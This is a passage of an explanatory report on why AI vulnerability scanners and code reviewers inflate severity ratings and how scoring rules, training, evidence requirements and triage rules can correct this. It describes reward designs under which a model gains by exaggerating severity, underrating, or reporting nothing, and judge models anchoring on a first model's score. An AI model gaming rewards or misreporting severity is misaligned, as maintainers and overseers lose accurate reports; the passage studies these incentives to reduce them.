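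A second model can lose its independence by reading the first model's rating. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which models acting as judges stayed close to an earlier score even after a warning to disregard it. It also cites Alexopoulos and colleagues, who found that AI code reviewers recovered their ability to detect problems when the researchers removed misleading information, but not when the researchers only warned the reviewers about it. Anthropic had a similar result with automatic mode, whose classifier judged actions less well when it could read the agent's messages and the output of its tools. Anthropic therefore shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands.

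## Tested ways to make severity ratings more accurate

A second model can only remove inflated ratings after the first model has produced them. Developers might prevent the inflation by training the first model differently, as long as the new reward favours honest probabilities.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Suppose a model says that a finding has a probability q of being severe, and the true probability is p. The Brier score penalizes the model by (1 − q)² if the finding turns out to be severe and by q² if it doesn't. The average penalty is

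p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The model can't change the last term, and the squared term before it is zero only when q equals p. A model that assigns a finding a 30% chance of being severe therefore minimizes its average penalty by reporting 30%. Reporting either 60% or 0% adds 0.09 to that penalty.

Some penalties that look just as sensible reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome (1 or 0), a model that estimated a 30% chance that a finding was severe would incur an average penalty of 0.42 by reporting 30%, but only 0.30 by reporting 0%. If its estimate were 70%, it would minimize the penalty by reporting 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that one published training method uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed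 measure of accuracy, which isn't a proper scoring rule.

For ordered levels, the same reasoning applies to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it low?" and "Is it medium or below?" The ranked probability score averages the Brier penalties for these questions, and an honest answer minimizes each one. Suppose a model believes a bug has a 60% chance of being low, 30% of being medium and 10% of being high. Its average penalty depends on what it reports:

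| Report | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| The honest probabilities | 0.165 |
| Certainly low | 0.25 |
| Certainly medium | 0.35 |
| Certainly high | 0.75 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with a Brier-based reward on questions that have known answers. The model gave an answer and its confidence q, and earned

correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model's confidence is honest, this averages p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, left this loophole open.

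Their main test resembles the problem of missing context, because each question required facts from two paragraphs and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error, same kind of question | Calibration error, six other question sets |
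|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model trained to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training with the combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. Asking the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the combined reward still had a large error of 0.21. With an error of that size, a model that is 80% confident might be right only 59% of the time.

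Later methods mostly change which confidence the reward applies to. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model attempt each question several times and uses its success rate to set the target for its stated confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to give a distribution over several answers, which is closer to what a severity rating needs.

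### Training on severity itself

Researchers have trained models to rate severity, but apparently not yet with a proper scoring rule. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, used 6,446 vulnerability reports with ratings from the NVD. A small model first learned to imitate written explanations of the correct CVSS answers. It then practised answering by itself, and for each CVSS question it earned

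1.5 − (steps from the correct answer) / (largest possible number of steps)

Calling a local attack a network attack is an error of two steps out of a possible three, so the model received 0.83 instead of 1.5. On vulnerabilities newer than the training data, the practice stage raised the F1 score for overall severity from 0.62 to 0.67. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 0.41.

This reward sensibly treats ratings that are too high and too low alike, but the model gains nothing by expressing uncertainty. Pan and colleagues also don't report whether the remaining errors are too high or too low, so the better F1 score doesn't show that training reduced inflation.

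A reward can even build inflation in. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *VulStamp*, rewarded a model in proportion to its confidence when it was right and penalized it in the same way when it was wrong. They gave more weight to severe vulnerabilities, because they consider missing one worse than overrating a mild one. Suppose a flaw has a 60% chance of being medium and a 40% chance of being critical, and the weights are the midpoints of the CVSS bands, 5.45 and 9.5. If the weight follows the true severity, claiming "medium" with full confidence earns

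0.6 × 5.45 − 0.4 × 9.5 = −0.53

on average, and claiming "critical" earns +0.53. The model should therefore call the flaw critical, although it is more likely to be medium. Removing the weights lowered the F1 score from 37.1% to 30.5%, so they did help the model sort vulnerabilities into levels. But Shen and colleagues, too, leave out whether its errors ran high or low.

*Minerva* (2026) trains a model on 32,000 tasks about cyber threats, including 1,900 that ask for CVSS answers, and gives partial credit for scores close to the published one. A better scoring rule would not settle which ratings to train on. *Minerva* and Pan and colleagues both use NVD ratings, and a model trained to predict these perfectly would also learn the NVD analysts' habit of assuming the worst when a description leaves something out. Maintainers' ratings would suit maintainers better, but there are far fewer of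 them. Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions, while Anthropic's November comparison covered 1,868 findings, with ratings from outside firms.

### Correcting ratings afterwards

A team that can't retrain a model can still correct its ratings by checking what past labels turned out to mean. In the invented evaluation of 200 findings used earlier to explain severity calibration, each label translates into these chances, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3:

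| Model's label | Findings | Chance of high | Chance of medium | Chance of low | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.50 |
| Medium | 60 | 10% | 65% | 25% | 1.85 |
| Low | 40 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 1.10 |

Over all 200 findings, the corrected levels average 2.025, exactly the reviewers' average. The mean signed error therefore falls from +0.275 to zero.

The correction helps much less with prioritizing the review queue. If the team replaces each label with the most likely level, every label stays the same. If it publishes the probabilities instead, all 100 findings labeled "high" get the same 60% chance of being truly high. A reviewer with time for 60 checks would still pick from those 100 at random and reach, on average, 36 of the 60 that are truly high.

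To do better, the team needs information that differs between findings with the same label. Suppose 60 of the 100 "high" findings describe attacks over a network and the other 40 describe attacks that need local access. If 48 of the network findings and 12 of the local ones are truly high, a reviewer who starts with the network group will find 48 truly high findings in the first 60 reviews.

Anthropic could make such a correction with the three sets of ratings it keeps. But its public ledger leaves out many findings that firms downgraded, so ratings corrected using the November table would probably still overstate severity to reviewers.

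Corrections also become outdated when the model or the code changes. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the separate model that estimated confidence had a calibration error of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones. A correction that a team develops on one project could similarly fail on the next.

### Asking for evidence as well as a label

A team can ask the model to answer each CVSS question, then calculate the score with the CVSS formula, instead of asking only for a severity label. This removes arithmetic mistakes. Feng and colleagues describe a set of answers that should have scored 10.0 but that two models scored 9.8. One model recalled a supposed official result, and the other made up a weight.

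It also gives a maintainer something specific to dispute. For example, a maintainer who knows that an attack is local can correct that one answer and recalculate the score without arguing about how bad the flaw feels.

The model still has to know the scoring rules. Pan and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 72 flaws that let an attacker store malicious code on a web page. CVSS's official examples always rate the scope of such flaws as changed, but the best model rated only 11 correctly. With similar worked examples in the prompt, it got 59 right. This mistake lowers the score, whereas models in Feng and colleagues' test made the opposite mistake, which raises it. Worked examples might therefore be a better remedy than telling a model to be less alarmist.

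In *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), the model gives probabilities for individual facts, such as a 92% chance that an attack exposed secrets. Software then combines these with a CVSS calculator. The paper also describes how structured evidence can lead to underrating. In its example, a flaw leaked administrators' passwords, but the model rated it low because the proof was in the report's narrative, not in the evidence field.

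Feng and colleagues tried a fuller structure on four bounty reports, with separate fields for the affected component, who controls the input, the conditions for an attack, what the attacker gains, what the demonstration showed, and which facts were unknown. The reporter's claims about consequences went into another field, which the model was told not to score. Claude Opus 5.5 gave three of the reports lower scores in this form, including the one about the missing password check described earlier.

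Lower scores weren't always more accurate. One report's score dropped from 9.8 to 7.8, although Huntr's published score was 9.4 and the NVD's was 9.8. Another report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted only the file that the demonstration had created and scored the flaw 4.0. Feng and colleagues conclude that telling a model to score only what a demonstration proved can make it stop too early. A reporter who gains from high ratings could also exaggerate in the new fields.

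A working reproduction is harder to fake than a filled-in form. The security firm SRLabs, in SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, recommends that a finding should count as work only if it comes with one of these:

- a minimal program that triggers the problem
- a test that fails
- an argument tracing how untrusted input reaches a sensitive action

The first two mainly establish that the bug exists. The third is more useful for judging severity because it requires the sender to explain how an attacker would reach the bug, but a model can write a plausible argument for a path that doesn't exist. SRLabs therefore leaves decisions about severity and impact to people. It gives no figures for how well these rules work, and it sells code audits by human experts.

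*CIVER* (2026) tests evidence differently, by training a code reviewer to soften its criticism once the alleged defect has been repaired. If the reviewer is just as critical of the repaired code, the criticism was probably false. Accurate reviews raised a coding agent's issue resolution rate by 32 percentage points, while false ones lowered it by 8. Like Jin and Chen's filter for proposed fixes, this checks validity. A similar test could check severity by adding a login requirement to a report and seeing whether the rating falls, but *CIVER* didn't try this.

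Evidence also has to help the person who reads it. Pan and colleagues asked eight security practitioners to answer the CVSS questions for 40 vulnerabilities while seeing the model's answers and reasoning. The model was wrong in 36 of 320 cases, and the practitioners chose the correct answer in 12 of those and missed the other 24. Pan and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in taking this as a sign that wrong answers are unlikely to mislead people. In 18 of the 24 misses, the public information was insufficient or the NVD's own answer was doubtful, but no comparison group worked without the model's answers, so the study can't show whether those answers contributed to the misses.

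### Refutation and blind rating

A model can also try to disprove a finding before a person sees it. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) describes a commercial scanner that "independently examines each finding before it reaches an analyst". In *Making Frontier Cybersecurity Capabilities Available to Defenders*, Anthropic says that Claude tries to "prove or disprove its own findings". Each finding that passes this check comes with separate confidence and severity ratings and steps to reproduce it.

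Rating confidence and severity separately is better than using a single label. But Anthropic describes the check as a way to reduce false positives, and a real bug with an inflated rating could easily pass it. The company offers customers' praise as evidence and publishes no error rates. The examiner may also share the finder's blind spots, because both are Claude.

Asking a model to refute a finding can bias it, just as asking it to find bugs can. The security researcher who applied Spence's signalling theory to vulnerability reports has a model audit each draft, then tells it to assume that the first audit was too lenient. The model will presumably then find something to downgrade whether or not the draft deserves it. Testing it on reports whose severity experts have already confirmed would show how often it downgrades a correct rating.

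In blind rating, one model extracts the facts and another rates them without seeing the original argument or label. This avoids asking for either verdict. Feng and colleagues' structured reports are the nearest published test, and they show that the extracting model's wording can still affect the score. In an early version, that model noted that the reporter had not claimed an account takeover, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the missing password check 2.4. When the extracting model only quoted the reporter's claims, Opus scored it 4.2.

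OpenAI's code reviewer deals with severity mainly by showing fewer comments. Developers can tell it to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or anything in between. Trębacz and colleagues found that the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code.

They also advise against using the same critic for training models and for helping people. A critic that grades a model's code during training can be oversensitive because no person has to read its warnings. One that helps people review code has to infer what the developer intended and keep the developer's trust. If a company reused its training critic as a review tool, developers would probably get many warnings about problems that don't matter to them.

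### Rules for senders and triagers

Maintainers who have no control over the models can still set rules for which reports they accept. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the team that handles reports about Google's Chrome browser, recommends a manual form of blind rating in which triagers skip the prose about impact and go straight to the code. They check that any vulnerabilities the report cites are real and relevant, then read the demonstration without running it. They can close a report that has neither a simple demonstration that looks workable nor a believable crash log.

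The guide also warns about demonstrations that modify the browser to call functions an attacker can't normally reach. Such a demonstration can produce a real crash without showing that an attacker could cause it, so a rule that only requires a reproduction would not exclude it.

This saves time, but triagers will sometimes reject real bugs. Claude's report of the OpenSC overflow didn't include a reproduction, yet the maintainer accepted it as a low-severity flaw. Chromium's guide doesn't say how many real bugs its triagers close under these rules. Checking a random sample of closed reports more thoroughly would give an estimate.

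Since October 26, 2026, low and medium severity problems in curl have belonged in its public issue tracker, so senders must consider severity before choosing where to report. *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that when the team judges a private report to be low or medium, it closes the report, publishes it and asks the sender to file it again in public, where anyone can contest the team's ratings. The rating changes how a problem reaches people, as it did in the hospitals that sorted drug warnings by severity.

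The rule is too new to compare reports from before and after it. It also depends on senders rarely understating a problem, which Stenberg says is true of curl's reports so far. That could change if models become better calibrated, because a model with no bias toward high ratings will sometimes rate a severe flaw too low. If the sender then reported the flaw to curl publicly, attackers could read about it before the team had a fix.

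Stenberg also asks senders for a patch and a program that triggers the problem. Tod Beardsley, in runZero's *LLMs are dual use, so use them*, adds signs users could look for to see whether someone has exploited the flaw, and a clear statement of any unusual conditions the attack needs. Only the statement of conditions directly improves the severity rating. A patch helps even when the rating is wrong, because the maintainer spends less time on the fix.

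Senders can check themselves too. After the company closed the inflated report described earlier, its author began putting every draft through six steps:

1. State the bug, the attacker and the consequence in one sentence.
2. Answer twelve questions about common exaggerations, such as calling a local attack remote.
3. Mark every claim as confirmed, inferred or unverified.
4. Score the draft from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including severity and evidence, and send it only if the total is at least 28 and no score is below 3.
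5. Write a plain technical title.
6. Confirm that the bug affects the latest version in its default configuration, and that the report is going to the right place.

The original report scored 11 out of 35, the author's correction scored 27, and the next report, which the author wrote with these steps in mind, scored 33. This is very weak evidence that the steps work, because the author designed them around the first report's faults and did all the scoring, and the 33-point report was still awaiting a decision. The author admits that the steps catch exaggeration but not understatement.

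### Underrating and silence

A model that loses reward for overrating can respond by lowering all its ratings. The Brier score and the ranked probability score don't reward this, but a penalty that is larger for overrating than for underrating can. Suppose developers take away three points for each level too high and one point for each level too low. A finding has a 50% chance of being high, 20% of being medium and 30% of being low. On average, the model loses 2.4 points by calling it high, 1.4 by calling it medium and 1.2 by calling it low. The model therefore does best by rating the finding low, even though high is the most likely level.

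Even under a fair scoring rule, a model that can only lose points on the findings it reports does best by reporting nothing. Developers could add a fixed bonus for each real finding. If the model gives honest probabilities, its average penalty under the ranked probability score is never above 0.25, so any larger bonus makes reporting a real finding worthwhile. But a fixed bonus rewards trivial bugs as much as serious ones, which encourages the model to report more bugs, however minor. A bonus that grows with the reference rating would favour serious bugs, and the model couldn't increase it by exaggerating its own severity label.

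*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests having the model always give its confidence and letting the user set the threshold below which the software hides answers. Averaging the reward over many possible thresholds gives the same formula that Damani and colleagues used. For vulnerability findings, each project could set its own threshold and keep the hidden findings for later checks.

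OpenAI deliberately chose to have its code reviewer withhold some comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and that authors change the code after 46% of those comments. Neither figure shows what the reviewer missed in the other 64% of changes. Their separate test of missed bugs used only problems that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't count serious bugs that nobody had noticed.

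Before adopting a remedy, a team should measure how many severe flaws the model rates low or doesn't report. To check for underrated flaws, it can have experts rate a random sample of the findings the model rated low, without seeing the model's ratings. If 2% of the low-rated findings should be high, the sample needs about 150 findings to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To check for unreported flaws, the team can run the model with and without the remedy on code with known severe flaws and count how many it reports each time. Some of these flaws can be planted so that the model can't have read about them.

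The team should also keep everything that a filter or a second model removes and have people check a random sample of it. Over the following months, the team can record severe bugs that others find in code the model passed as safe. For OpenAI's Codex Security, the same counts from before and after its beta would show whether the tool only became more accurate or also started to underrate and omit severe flaws.
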